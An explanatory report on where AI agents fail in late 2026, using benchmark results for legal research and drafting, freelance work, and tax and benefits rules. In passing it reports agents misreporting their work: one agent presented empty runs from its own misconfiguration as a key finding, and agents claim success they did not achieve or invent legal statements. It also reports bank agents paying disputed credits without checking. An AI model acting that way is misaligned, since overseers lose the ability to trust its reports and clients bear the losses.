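# Where AI agents still fail in 2026: legal and medical judgement, real-time safety-critical control, and unstructured legacy data

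## What it means for an agent to fail reliably

An AI agent is software in which an AI model works through a task in many steps, using tools such as web search, files or other programs. The model is the trained part. It takes in text or images and produces text, which may be an answer or an instruction to a tool. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that carries out those instructions, returns the results, stores notes between steps and sets limits on time, money and access. An agent that reads a client's email, compares two hundred files and corrects a spreadsheet needs a good harness, while a chatbot that answers a single question needs hardly any. Any score such an agent gets reflects both its model and its harness.

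By December 2026, agents finish a lot of work that used to take skilled people hours or days. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that in prerelease testing, the model behind both names designed three working electronic devices from scratch. It also formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it so that a computer can check every line. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating desktop software, at roughly 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7% and roughly 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads the leaderboard of Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* with 75.5% on multi-hour assignments in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting.

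The claim that agents "reliably fail" at some kind of work can mean three things. An agent may fail on nearly every attempt, which a few dozen trials are enough to show, and which an employer can plan around by leaving the work to people. It may fail on a predictable share of attempts, say one in three, although nobody knows beforehand which ones. Or it may succeed often, perhaps nineteen times in twenty, in a job that tolerates only one error in a thousand. In this third case, the agent's score shows failure only when compared with the rate the job requires, so somebody has to state that rate and say whether it comes from a regulation, a contract, or the record of the people who do the work now.

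The difference matters because an error in one draft out of twenty is a nuisance if an editor reads every draft, but the same error rate would rule out a controller for a chemical plant. The evidence for each kind of work therefore has to show which of the three readings fits, if any.

### Measuring success

Researchers who test agents on professional work usually write a rubric, a list of separate requirements that a good answer must meet. They can then calculate two scores. The criterion pass rate is the share of requirements that an answer meets, averaged over tasks. The all-pass rate is the share of tasks in which the answer meets every requirement. If an agent does ten tasks with ten requirements each and misses one requirement in each task, its criterion pass rate is 90% and its all-pass rate is zero.

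Something close to this happened at Epoch AI, a research group that tested agents on its own routine work, from graphic design to planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. Yet Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including newer ones, and none met the standard for employees. The task set leans towards failure, however. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

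An all-pass rate is only as meaningful as the requirements behind it. One task in *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), a test of everyday assistant work, asks for a restaurant recommendation and the exact files that settled the budget and the timing. Of 846 attempts, 828 picked the right restaurant, but only 220 met all nine requirements, and 518 failed solely because they did not name the files. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) treats this as a real weakness, because an agent can find the right information and still leave it out of the final answer. The omission would hardly matter to someone who just wants dinner, but it would matter to an auditor or to a judge reading a legal brief, where a missing or wrong source can defeat an otherwise sound argument.

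Pass^k (read "pass to the k") is the chance that k separate attempts at the same task all succeed, while the more lenient pass@k is the chance that at least one does. Because human experts are slow and expensive, another language model, called an AI judge, often grades whether an attempt succeeded.

### How small errors add up

An agent that must get many steps right in a row can fail often even if it seldom errs on any one of them. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, then the chance that all succeed is p multiplied by itself n times:

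P(all succeed) = p^n

If an agent has a 99% chance of succeeding at each step, independently of the others, it will complete twenty steps without a failure 82% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to 36%. To complete all twenty steps 95% of the time, the agent would need a success rate of about 99.7% per step. Even at 99% per step, it is more likely than not to fail at least once in 69 steps. The same arithmetic applies to tasks with several requirements. ShellBench's rubrics average eight criteria, so an agent that met each one 94% of the time, independently, would pass about 61% of the tasks.

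Independence is only an approximation. The exact formula multiplies the chance that the first step succeeds by the chance that the second succeeds given that the first did, and so on. Those chances need not be equal, and not every wrong step is fatal. A programming agent can run a test, get an error message and redo the step, so the simple formula underestimates its chance of success. In other cases one mistake spoils everything after it. Hong and colleagues describe a pilot experiment at Epoch in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those empty runs as a key finding about what the models could do. The two errors were not independent, because the second arose from the first.

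Tasks also differ in difficulty, which greatly affects how often an agent succeeds repeatedly at the same task. If an agent always completes one of two tasks and never completes the other, its single-attempt score is 50%. If every attempt independently had a 50% chance of success, the agent would succeed three times in a row 12.5% of the time. The true average is still 50%, because the agent completes the easy task every time. In general, if p is the agent's chance of completing a given task, the average of p³ over a set of tasks is never smaller than the cube of the average p.

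### Three attempts at the same task

ShellBench allows a direct check. Its 100 tasks follow patterns in more than ten million real requests to personal assistants. Each task starts with a short request and a folder of realistic files, many outdated or contradictory. An attempt passes only if it meets every requirement. The first results, from November 2026, covered twelve models. The December revision covers nineteen, in five harnesses and at three reasoning-effort settings. One pairing of model and harness was left out, and every other combination got three attempts at each task, for 84,600 attempts in all.

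GPT-6 Astra has the highest average, passing 62.5% of single attempts. If its attempts were independent and all tasks equally hard, it would pass three in a row 24% of the time, but the measured rate is twice that. The table compares the prediction with what Koc and colleagues measured.

| Result of three attempts by GPT-6 Astra | Prediction under independence | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| All three pass | 24.4% | 48.8% |
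| One or two pass | 70.3% | 26.3% |
| None passes | 5.3% | 24.9% |

Assuming that attempts are independent underestimates how often an agent succeeds repeatedly and greatly overestimates how often retrying rescues a failure. In about a quarter of the groups of three attempts, the agent failed every time, which is roughly what "fails on nearly every attempt" means. In about half, it succeeded every time. Mixed results were much less common than independence would predict from the single-attempt score of 62.5%. The pattern is even stronger in weak models. GPT-6 Luna passed 18.8% of single attempts, which would imply a 0.7% chance of passing three in a row, but it passed all three 8.5% of the time.

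The overall rate, by contrast, is steady. Within any one harness, GPT-6 Astra's pass rate varied between the three rounds of attempts with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 2.5 percentage points. So it is also fair to say that the same agent fails on a predictable share of attempts at these tests, as long as the mix of tasks stays the same. The share changes with the mix. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which leads on Mercor's banking, law and consulting tasks, passed 48.9% of ShellBench attempts at its highest effort setting.

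The score also depends on the harness and the effort setting. GPT-6 Astra passed 65.3% of attempts in a harness called Pi and 55.4% in Claude Code. At the highest effort setting, GPT-6.2 Astra led instead, at 66.4%. Grading adds more noise. Human annotators regraded a sample of single criteria without seeing the AI judge's verdicts, and they agreed with it on 89.9% of the 278 decisions for which they had a reference answer. They upheld 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. Each task has eight criteria, so such errors can add up in either direction, and nobody regraded whole tasks. The 62.5% is therefore a reasonable estimate, but its decimal place means little.

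### How quickly a list of failures ages

Scores also go out of date, sometimes within a few months. The Remote Labor Index, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI launched in October 2025, gives agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, 3D design, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the set contains 240 projects worth $144,000 in total.

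When the index launched, the best agent scored 2.5%. In mid-2026 the best rate was still under 5%, and HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* quoted Udari Madhushani Sehwag, a Scale AI researcher who worked on the index, as not expecting "a rapid jump". But the next set of results, in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. By the end of the year, an employer who had ruled out agents in mid-2026 because of the index was relying on a figure about ten times too low.

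Better models account for only part of that rise. For the mid-2026 runs, the Center for AI Safety used stronger harnesses that let agents operate more than thirty professional programs on a full desktop. Each project could take up to 24 hours and cost up to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent criticised each result so that the first could revise it. These changes are legitimate, since companies can use the same methods, but the series therefore tracks whole systems and cannot isolate the models' share of the gain. Agents no longer fail nearly every freelance project, as they did when the success rate was 2.5%, but at 41.3% a client who needs professional-standard work would still be disappointed more often than not.

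In the index's mid-2026 results, the Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates were flat or rose slightly with the time a job would take a professional. If errors simply compounded step by step, agents should fail more often on longer jobs, so the result is a reason for caution about the compounding formula. Agents still could not transcribe music, which is quick work for a trained musician, but they finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. Task length is therefore a poor guide to where agents fail, at least across work as varied as this.

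### What the difficult kinds of work have in common

A better guide is what happens when the work goes wrong. Law, medicine, the application of tax and benefit rules, advice to the public, control of fast machinery and the handling of old records are very different subjects, but in all of them mistakes tend to have serious consequences, it takes time to tell correct work from incorrect work, and the instructions leave out much of what matters.

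Which measure to use depends on the consequences of a mistake. If a failed attempt does no harm and a quick test exposes it, a user can run GPT-6 Astra three times on a ShellBench task and keep whichever attempt passes, so the relevant figure is the 75.1% of cases in which at least one succeeds. Much programming and formal mathematics works this way, because software tests and proof checkers can show within minutes whether an attempt is correct. If the first attempt already moves money or reaches a patient, the relevant figure is 62.5%. For a user who needs the same task to come out right every time, it is closer to 48.8%. Some errors on ShellBench would be costly outside a test. On a task about freight charges, 340 of 846 attempts broke a rule against recommending a duplicate payment, an incorrect invoice total or the release of money for the wrong month.

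When an agent's work is slow to check, people can't simply have it try again until it succeeds. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for its freelance projects and tuned it on older models. On newer models, the judge was too lenient. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%, though it still ranked the models in nearly the right order. Judging one of these projects properly means opening the files in professional software and inspecting them as a client would, which agents do badly. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. Checking is even harder when agents report success they haven't achieved.

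A second model is a weaker safeguard than it may seem, because models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn’t move* examines tasks in which agents must follow company policy. When two models from different laboratories both failed a task, they shared at least one identical error 71% of the time, against a baseline of 30%. Toloka has an interest in the finding because it sells data and testing services to AI developers, but the direction is plausible, since the laboratories train on much of the same public text. If two models each had a 5% error rate and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on one case in 400, but shared blind spots make this happen more often.

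Agents also fail to meet requirements that the request doesn't spell out. The typical ShellBench request is 43 words long and comes with 188 files, so most of the constraints on a good answer are somewhere in those files. In one task, the plan had to cover a child's school pickup between 3:45 and 4:10 p.m., and 646 of 846 attempts failed to do so adequately, some perhaps just by leaving it out. That information was at least written down. Epoch staff instead conveyed what they wanted through examples, giving Claude Fable 5.1 many of the group's charts and asking for a new one in the same style. It returned a graphic too cluttered to communicate well, while an Epoch designer with the same assignment drew something clean and simple.

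## Legal research and drafting

When an AI agent fails at legal work in late 2026, it usually produces a document that is well organised and mostly correct but omits something essential, such as a deadline, a dollar amount, one contract out of eight, or the court decision that settles the question. An omission can do as much harm as a wrong answer. If a memo to a company buying another leaves out a licence that changes with the ownership, the buyer may find out only after it has paid.

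### From client files to a score

The most detailed evidence comes from the Legal Agent Benchmark, a set of test tasks built by Harvey, a company that develops AI agents for law firms. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes how the benchmark imitates the way a large firm assigns work. Each task provides a folder of files about one client's case or deal, some of them irrelevant, and an instruction of about fifty words, written as a partner would write to a junior lawyer. The instruction states what the partner wants but gives little detail about how the result should look. The agent must work out which files matter, read them together and produce a finished document, called the deliverable.

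Experts wrote a rubric of pass-or-fail criteria for each deliverable, and AI judges apply it. Harvey's main score is the all-pass rate, the share of tasks completed.

One task concerns the fictional takeover of a software company for $458 million. The agent must find the clauses in the company's contracts that take effect when its ownership changes, then write a memo that assesses the risk to the deal and recommends what to do. The files include eight important contracts and distractions such as an annual report and a pay plan. Harvey planted nine legal issues in them and grades the memo on 57 criteria. Some criteria check a single fact, such as whether the memo mentions that an exclusive licence becomes non-exclusive after the takeover. Others require the agent to add up the client's total financial exposure, or to reconcile contracts that define a change of control differently.

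The public set has about 1,250 tasks in 24 areas of law, with more than 75,000 criteria. Harvey keeps another 120 tasks private, and Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, runs agents on those. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), agents can read, search and edit files and run commands, but have no internet access. Two AI judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade each deliverable separately. The final score averages their two all-pass rates, so a deliverable that only one judge passes counts as half a success.

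On 19 November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led the 44 models on the leaderboard. It met 96.3% of the criteria and completed 27.1% of the tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra met 94.6% and completed 16.3%. Claude Fable 5.2, which does very well on freelance projects, completed only 5.0% at $19.37 per task, while Muse Ember completed 25.0% at $0.12 per task.

### Why the misses bunch together

The gap between 96.3% and 27.1% looks enormous, but the compounding formula predicts a wider one. With 75,000 criteria spread over some 1,200 tasks, the public set averages about 62 criteria per task. Suppose the private tasks are similar, and Gemini 4 Argon has a 96.3% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others. Its chance of completing a task is then

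0.963^62 ≈ 0.097

or about 10%. It actually completed nearly three times as many, so its misses must bunch together in some tasks and leave others clean. At 3.7% of 62 criteria, it misses 2.3 per task on average. Since more than a quarter of its deliverables have no misses, the rest have a little over three each.

Some of this bunching comes from the length of the criteria lists, which run from 23 to 194 items in the public set. An agent that meets each criterion 96.3% of the time, independently, would complete 42% of tasks with 23 criteria and almost none of those with 194. The criteria also depend on one another. In the takeover task, each planted issue has between four and nine criteria, covering the facts, the severity, the money at stake and the recommended action. An agent that overlooks one clause can miss all the criteria for that issue.

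Three missed criteria may therefore come from a single oversight, which makes the draft easier for a lawyer to repair if the lawyer finds it. It also means that, near the top of the scale, a small difference in criteria met can accompany a large difference in completed tasks. Gemini 4 Argon leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 1.7 percentage points on criteria and by nearly 11 points on completed tasks.

The best scores have risen quickly. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 7.1%, when Harvey ran the first tests in May 2026. In July, the testing company Artificial Analysis put Claude Fable 5 at 14.2% (*Announcing Harvey LAB-AA*, 2026). These figures and the 27.1% of November aren't directly comparable, because the testers used different harnesses and judges. Harvey also corrected the private tasks in between and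 removed 17 criteria that no agent could have met. Because an agent must meet every criterion to pass a task, as many as 17 of the 120 tasks may have been impossible before the correction. Still, it was fair to say in May that the best legal agents failed on nearly every attempt, and by November it no longer was.

### Complete but false

A list of required points won't catch a false statement about something that isn't on the list. Harvey's studies with legal professionals had shown that invented statements strongly affect which documents lawyers prefer. The current version of Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, built with Harvey, therefore adds a check of each deliverable against the client's files, separate from the three AI judges who grade it on the criteria. The task scores zero, however many criteria the deliverable meets, if it contains a material hallucination, meaning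 an invented or false statement that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. Smaller errors are recorded but don't affect the score.

The table shows five of the systems with the highest scores in November 2026, each at its maximum effort setting.

| System | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
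| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Astra for Law 6.2, an OpenAI system with its own index of legal sources, has the best score, but it leads GPT-6.2 Astra by only about seven tasks out of 120, which is too few to read much into. Muse Spark 1.3 meets more of the criteria than GPT-6.2 Astra, but it averages 1.68 material hallucinations per task, or about 200 over the 120 tasks, compared with about seven for GPT-6.2 Astra. A firm that chose its agent by criterion pass rate alone would pick Muse Spark 1.3 and then have to search every document for statements the files don't support.

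A cautious agent need not be less complete, since Claude Fable 5.2 meets fewer criteria than either OpenAI system and invents far more. A trade-off may still partly explain Muse Spark 1.3's results, because an agent that asserts more will cover more of the required points and also get more things wrong.

### Finding the law

In Harvey's tasks, the agent works from a closed set of files, but in legal research it has to find the relevant authorities (statutes, regulations and court decisions) itself. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 413 open-ended questions about United States law. Fifteen practising attorneys, with an average of 15 years' experience, wrote and reviewed the questions. Each question took about four hours of attorney time and came with a model answer, a list of sources and an average of 9.4 criteria that the attorneys considered necessary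 for a correct answer.

In one published example, a Virginia haulage company leases two refrigerated trailers through a finance company. The compressors fail, the manufacturer goes bankrupt, and the haulier stops paying. The agent must advise whether the haulier may withhold payment and whether the finance company is liable for the defects. The answer depends on special rules for finance leases, under which a business customer that has accepted the goods must generally keep paying even if they break down.

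The agents could search the web and a database of court opinions, open and store documents, and search what they had stored. They had three hours per question. To pass, an answer had to meet every criterion and cite authority, and every link had to be valid. On the trailer question, Kimi K2.6 used its tools 174 times and met every criterion, but it failed because it cited no authority. Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight valid authorities but failed because it missed one criterion.

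Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result, with 42.9% of its answers fully correct. Its answers met 85.4% of the criteria, weighted by importance. Drozdov and colleagues found that many of the unmet criteria weren't trivial. Across the thirteen models, about 41% of the failures involved a criterion of the highest weight, such as the central legal conclusion. The other failed answers often lacked a specific statute or controlling decision. In a further 4.3% of runs, the answer met every criterion and failed only the source check, the kind of error that has embarrassed lawyers in court.

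Without tools, the models' average all-pass rate fell by 22.5 percentage points, and that of Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 42.9% to 8.7%. The strongest agents got most of their advantage from finding and reading the law rather than recalling it from training. More searching did not help by itself. Kimi K2.6 used its tools 112 times per question, compared with about 29 for Claude Opus 4.8, but got only 15.5% right.

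The agents' clearest weakness was on questions where authorities conflict or have to be combined, such as when courts disagree or several bodies of law apply to the same facts. The average all-pass rate on these questions was 20.4%, compared with 29.9% on the rest. Every model showed this gap, which narrowed somewhat but remained after the researchers adjusted for the number of criteria and sources. Questions about whether an old rule was still good law were no harder than average. Finding out whether a later decision has overturned an earlier one is largely a matter of searching, while deciding what follows from two decisions that are both still valid takes legal reasoning.

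Vals AI, where Drozdov and colleagues work, keeps a live board for newer models. According to Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon led on 5 November 2026 with 55.77%. That score corresponds exactly to 116 correct answers out of 208, the size of the private test set in the paper. It can't come from all 413 questions, since 230 correct answers would give 55.69% and 231 would give 55.93%. The board's counts for each area of law are also about half those in the paper. The smaller set seems about as hard as the full one, because Claude Opus 4.8 scores 43.75% on the board and 42.9% in the paper. The best score on the same 208 questions therefore rose by 12 points in a few months.

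With so few questions, each one is worth about half a point and the standard error is more than three points. The top five models are within one point of one another, so their order isn't meaningful. Differences between areas of law are much larger. The leading models answered 80% of the health law questions correctly, but the best result in family law was 45.5%, though on only 22 questions.

### What the agents leave out

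In *Parthenon Law*, Geng and Liu (2026) audited one agent's work on all 1,251 public tasks in Harvey's benchmark to find out what it missed. The agent was GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's programming harness. It met 79.8% of the criteria and completed 3.8% of the tasks, which left 15,171 failed criteria to sort.

| What was wrong | Share of failed criteria |
|---|---|
| Missing fact, party or document detail | 23.1% |
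| Missing or wrong number, date or deadline | 16.5% |
| Missing legal rule or condition | 9.6% |
| Wrong format or missing section | 8.5% |
| A listed source, issue or clause left untreated | 6.2% |
| Severity or impact missing or misjudged | 4.1% |
| Missing reference to a source | 4.0% |
| Risk identified but no remedy proposed | 3.4% |
| Related documents not reconciled | 0.1% |
| Other | 24.5% |

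The categories are rough because a program assigned each failure to the first category whose keywords appeared in the judge's explanation. A quarter of the failures matched no category. The figure for documents that the agent failed to reconcile is probably tiny because any such failure involving a number or a date would already have gone into another row. Even so, most failures in the large categories involve no subtle question of law. The information was in the files, and the agent often opened the right file but left the information out.

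In a memo on competition law, for instance, the agent went through all 11 documents but omitted the numerical thresholds for market concentration and some damaging phrases from the companies' own papers. In a memo on a loan agreement, it left out the formula for the borrower's earnings and its caps. Some errors were more basic. When asked about the effect of a European data protection decision, the agent listed 28 documents and then analysed a different decision. The mix of errors was similar in all 24 areas of law, although some areas had many more errors than others.

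If the errors are this mechanical, checking should help. Geng and Liu built a system called Parthenon that gives the same models legal checklists and tools that compare every number and date in a draft with the files. With it, GPT-5.5 met 89.9% of the criteria and completed 11.0% of the tasks, nearly three times as many as before. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 82.8% to 90.2% of criteria, but it completed 150 tasks, only two more than without the system. Better checking evidently removes many errors but sometimes leaves at least one in a draft. Harvey's traces from May show a similar but smaller effect. Agents that revised their draft after checking it completed 1.5 percentage points more tasks on average, and those that skipped the review completed 1.2 points fewer. This is a correlation, since stronger models may also be more likely to revise.

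*PatentAgentBench* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 510 cases of patent work, including searching and drafting. The best combination of model and harness averaged 38.4 out of 100 over eight kinds of work, each with its own measure. In searches for earlier inventions, the agents found only a fraction of the relevant patents. Their draft applications had the right structure but lacked useful dependent claims, the narrower claims that an inventor can fall back on if the broad ones fail. The researchers have a commercial interest in the subject because they work for PatSnap, which sells patent software. Their finding still fits Harvey's, since in both cases the documents look right but lack some of the protection the client is paying for.

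### Is all-or-nothing grading too strict?

One objection to all-or-nothing grading is that no sensible employer would throw away a 40-page memo because it lacks one date. Harvey answers that a report which finds eight of ten risks "is not 80% useful; it is materially incomplete", because either of the missing two could change the terms of the deal. That is persuasive for risks, but less so for every item on a list of 62, since Harvey's criteria also cover formatting, and nearly a tenth of GPT-5.5's failures in the Parthenon audit concerned the form of the document. The objection is weaker against Legal Research Bench, where the lists are shorter and the attorneys kept only what a correct answer must contain.

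How useful an incomplete draft is depends on who reads it. For a supervising lawyer who knows the files, a document that meets 96% of the criteria may save many hours even if it is never complete. Geng and Liu put the cost of their best system at 81 cents per task, excluding review, against an estimated $4,399 for a lawyer's time. But many people have no lawyer to fill the gaps. In *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026) found that at least one party represented itself in 16.8% of non-prisoner civil cases in United States federal courts in fiscal 2025, after almost two decades between 9.5% and 12.1%. They consider the rise consistent with AI making it cheaper to draft court papers. For these people, the draft is the final version, so the all-pass rate is a much more useful measure.

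Lawyers can also judge AI work more favourably when they assess a document as a whole. Thomson Reuters (2026) had experienced attorneys review its own product, CoCounsel Legal, on 50 tasks that would take a lawyer about six hours each. The attorneys preferred the product's response to an expert's reference answer on nearly 40% of the tasks, though the company chose the test. An answer can be better overall than an expert's and still miss an item on a checklist, so this result doesn't contradict the low all-pass rates.

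Rubrics may measure the quality of legal work poorly, if at all. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 answer 30 tasks from an older Harvey benchmark at three intended levels of quality. Practising attorneys then scored answers against a rubric and, separately, chose the better of two answers. On a scale where 1 means that the resulting order matches the intended one and 0 means no relation, the comparisons reached 0.908 and the rubrics 0.150. AI graders showed the same pattern. The difference was smaller for individual judgements, where the comparisons favoured the intended answer 66.9% of the time and the rubrics 54.2%. Guessing would give 50%.

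The intended order came from giving one model different prompts, so it is only a proxy for real quality. The rubrics also awarded points and did not require a perfect score. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a ranking by criteria as a ranking of the quality of legal work. It gives much less reason to doubt the individual misses, because whether a memo omits a deadline doesn't depend on how well the rest is written.

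### How far do the judges' mistakes lower the scores?

To check Legal Research Bench's AI judge, GPT-5.4, researchers compared its verdicts with the majority verdicts of three attorneys on 45 answers, covering 341 criteria in total. The judge agreed with the attorneys on 87.4% of the criteria. It passed 5.6% that the attorneys failed and failed 7.0% that they passed, so it was slightly stricter than the attorneys. It also agreed with them on whether the whole answer passed in 39 of the 45 cases (86.7%). The attorneys agreed with one another at a similar rate, 87.9%.

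Judge error therefore can't explain most of the failures on this test. Even if the judge had been too harsh on all six disputed answers, correcting those errors would add only 13 percentage points. Adding that to Claude Opus 4.8's 42.9% would still leave more than four in ten of its answers incomplete. However, the sample is small, and the attorneys' disagreements with each other suggest that even a flawless answer wouldn't always pass.

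Harvey's longer lists of criteria are more exposed to this problem. If the judges wrongly failed just 1% of the criteria, independently, a perfect deliverable with 62 criteria would pass only 54% of the time. The effect would be smaller if the judges' mistakes cluster as the agents' do, which they may. GPT-6.2 Astra also scores about the same with different judges and harnesses, which is reassuring. It gets 16.3% at Vals AI and 15.0% at Artificial Analysis, where the score includes the penalty for hallucinations. But AI judges can share a mistake, and only lawyers regrading whole deliverables could show how close to 100% a perfect agent would come. Until then, the 27.1% figure is evidence that agents often leave something out, but not an exact measure of how often.

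### Lawyers on the same questions

Geng and Liu point out that nobody has run a controlled test of human lawyers on Harvey's benchmark. Their comparison sets the lawyers' accuracy at 100% because a finished document is supposed to meet that standard. But real lawyers miss things, and a tired associate with 28 documents and three hours might not meet all the criteria either. The low all-pass rates therefore show that agents fall short of the ideal, but not that they do worse than the people who now do the work.

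The best direct comparison suggests the opposite. For Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a report on legal research published in October 2025, law firms supplied 200 questions about United States law. ChatGPT and three specialised legal tools, none from the largest vendors of such tools, answered them in July 2025. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions using any resources except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the sources for 40%, and clarity and suitability for 10%.

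The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the lawyers scored 71% and the products between 79% and 81%, according to the legal technology site LawSites. The AI products did better on 150 of the questions, by an average of 31 percentage points. These were 2025 systems, and the agents of late 2026 are stronger. On self-contained research questions, therefore, AI does at least as well as lawyers.

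The grading rule also affects these results, because this report gave partial credit. Vals AI notes that the lawyers tended to write short, direct answers, which were often correct but left out elements of the reference answer. All-pass grading would fail those incomplete answers, so the lawyers might have done badly under it. The AI products might have too, and the published averages can't show which group would have scored higher.

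The lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question. Their advantage was in work that required a deeper understanding of context, judgement in combining sources, or the law of several jurisdictions. The agents in Legal Research Bench lost points on much the same kinds of work. The lawyers also had fewer answers that scored zero, though some of the products' zeros may reflect technical faults, since two of the tools returned nothing a combined seven times. The test was easier for software than work in a law office would be, because each question arrived complete, with the jurisdiction to search, and neither the lawyers nor the products could ask for more facts.

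## Rules with exceptions: tax, benefits and banking

Tax offices, benefits agencies and banks mostly need a number or a decision, such as the tax due, the monthly allowance, or whether to raise a customer's credit limit. Wrong numbers are hard to spot, although the work can seem easier than legal research, where authorities conflict, because the rules are usually written down. A lawyer may notice that a memo skips a contract, but nothing about a tax bill of $16,564 suggests that it should have been $15,644.

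*RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the case behind those figures. A taxpayer has a long-term capital gain of $35,000 and a short-term loss of $5,000. The rules require combining the two before calculating how much income gets the lower capital gains rates. An agent running on Qwen3.8-Flash found the worksheet for the later calculations but missed the rule for combining the gain and loss, which was elsewhere in the files. It treated the loss alone as the net result, so the gain lost its lower rates and the tax came out $920 too high. The agent then read more of the worksheet and checked its output, but still didn't find the rule. When the researchers gave it the relevant rules, it reached the right answer in six steps instead of fifteen.

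### Six places to go wrong

To apply a regulation, an agent has to find the relevant rule, choose the version in force for the date and place, notice any exception, establish the facts the exception depends on, apply the threshold, and carry the result into the next calculation.

In the capital gains case, the error occurred at the start. An agent that misses a rule rarely notices, because it can still reach an answer using the rules it found.

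Choosing the wrong version of a rule is just as hard to spot. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) includes the 2025 limit on deducting state and local taxes in its coded version of the US tax forms. That limit is $40,000 for most taxpayers, up from $10,000 in 2024. An agent that recalls the old limit from training will apply a real rule correctly, but to the wrong year. The 2025 limit also has nested exceptions. It shrinks by 30 cents for every dollar of income above $500,000, but never below $10,000. At an income of $560,000, the limit is $22,000. At $650,000, the reduction alone would bring it to minus $5,000, so the $10,000 minimum applies.

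An exception is easy to overlook when the request fits the usual rule. In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) describe a bank customer who has lost a wallet and asks the agent to freeze a card. Under the card's policy, and given its transaction record, the agent must cancel it instead. This is an edge case, where an exception, a threshold or a conflict between rules changes the usual answer.

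In another bank task, a customer claims that the bank has approved all his disputes and asks for the credits. The bank's system shows a dispute still under review, but many agents pay without checking.

Comparing a sum with a threshold is relatively easy, but an agent must also use the result correctly in the next step. One RuleTrek case is set in a fantasy game where a protective spell saves a patient once and then expires. Qwen3.8-Flash found that rule but kept the spell active after its first use, so it got the patient's later treatment wrong. An agent could make the same mistake with a tax allowance that a client used up last year.

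An error at any of these points tends to carry through to the final result, because each later step relies on the earlier result. Rechecking the arithmetic won't catch the error if the calculations are correct.

### An exception to an exception

Suppose a city pays tenants a monthly housing allowance equal to their rent minus 30% of their income. Tenants with savings over $10,000 get nothing, but unspent personal injury compensation doesn't count as savings for a set period after the tenant receives it. That period was 12 months until 1 July 2026, when the city extended it to 24 months, including for payments that tenants had already received. Anyone who gets the allowance also pays only half the usual local tax of $120 a month.

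A tenant applies on 1 September 2026. She pays $1,000 in rent, earns $1,800 a month and has $14,000 in savings, including $6,000 left from an injury payment she received in March 2025.

| | Plausible wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Injury money | Counts as savings | Exempt until March 2027 |
| Savings that count | $14,000 | $8,000 |
| Over the $10,000 limit? | Yes | No |
| Monthly allowance | $0 | $1,000 − 30% of $1,800 = $460 |
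| Monthly local tax | $120 | $60 |

The wrong answer costs her $520 a month, and an agent can reach it through two mistakes. It may overlook the exemption, or it may find the old version and conclude that the exemption ran out in March 2026. The refusal letter would list her savings as $14,000 and the limit as $10,000. Both figures are correct, so a reviewer who compares the letter with her bank statement will find no error. If the statement shows only the balance, the agent can't determine the right answer unless it asks where the money came from.

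### Finding the rule or applying it

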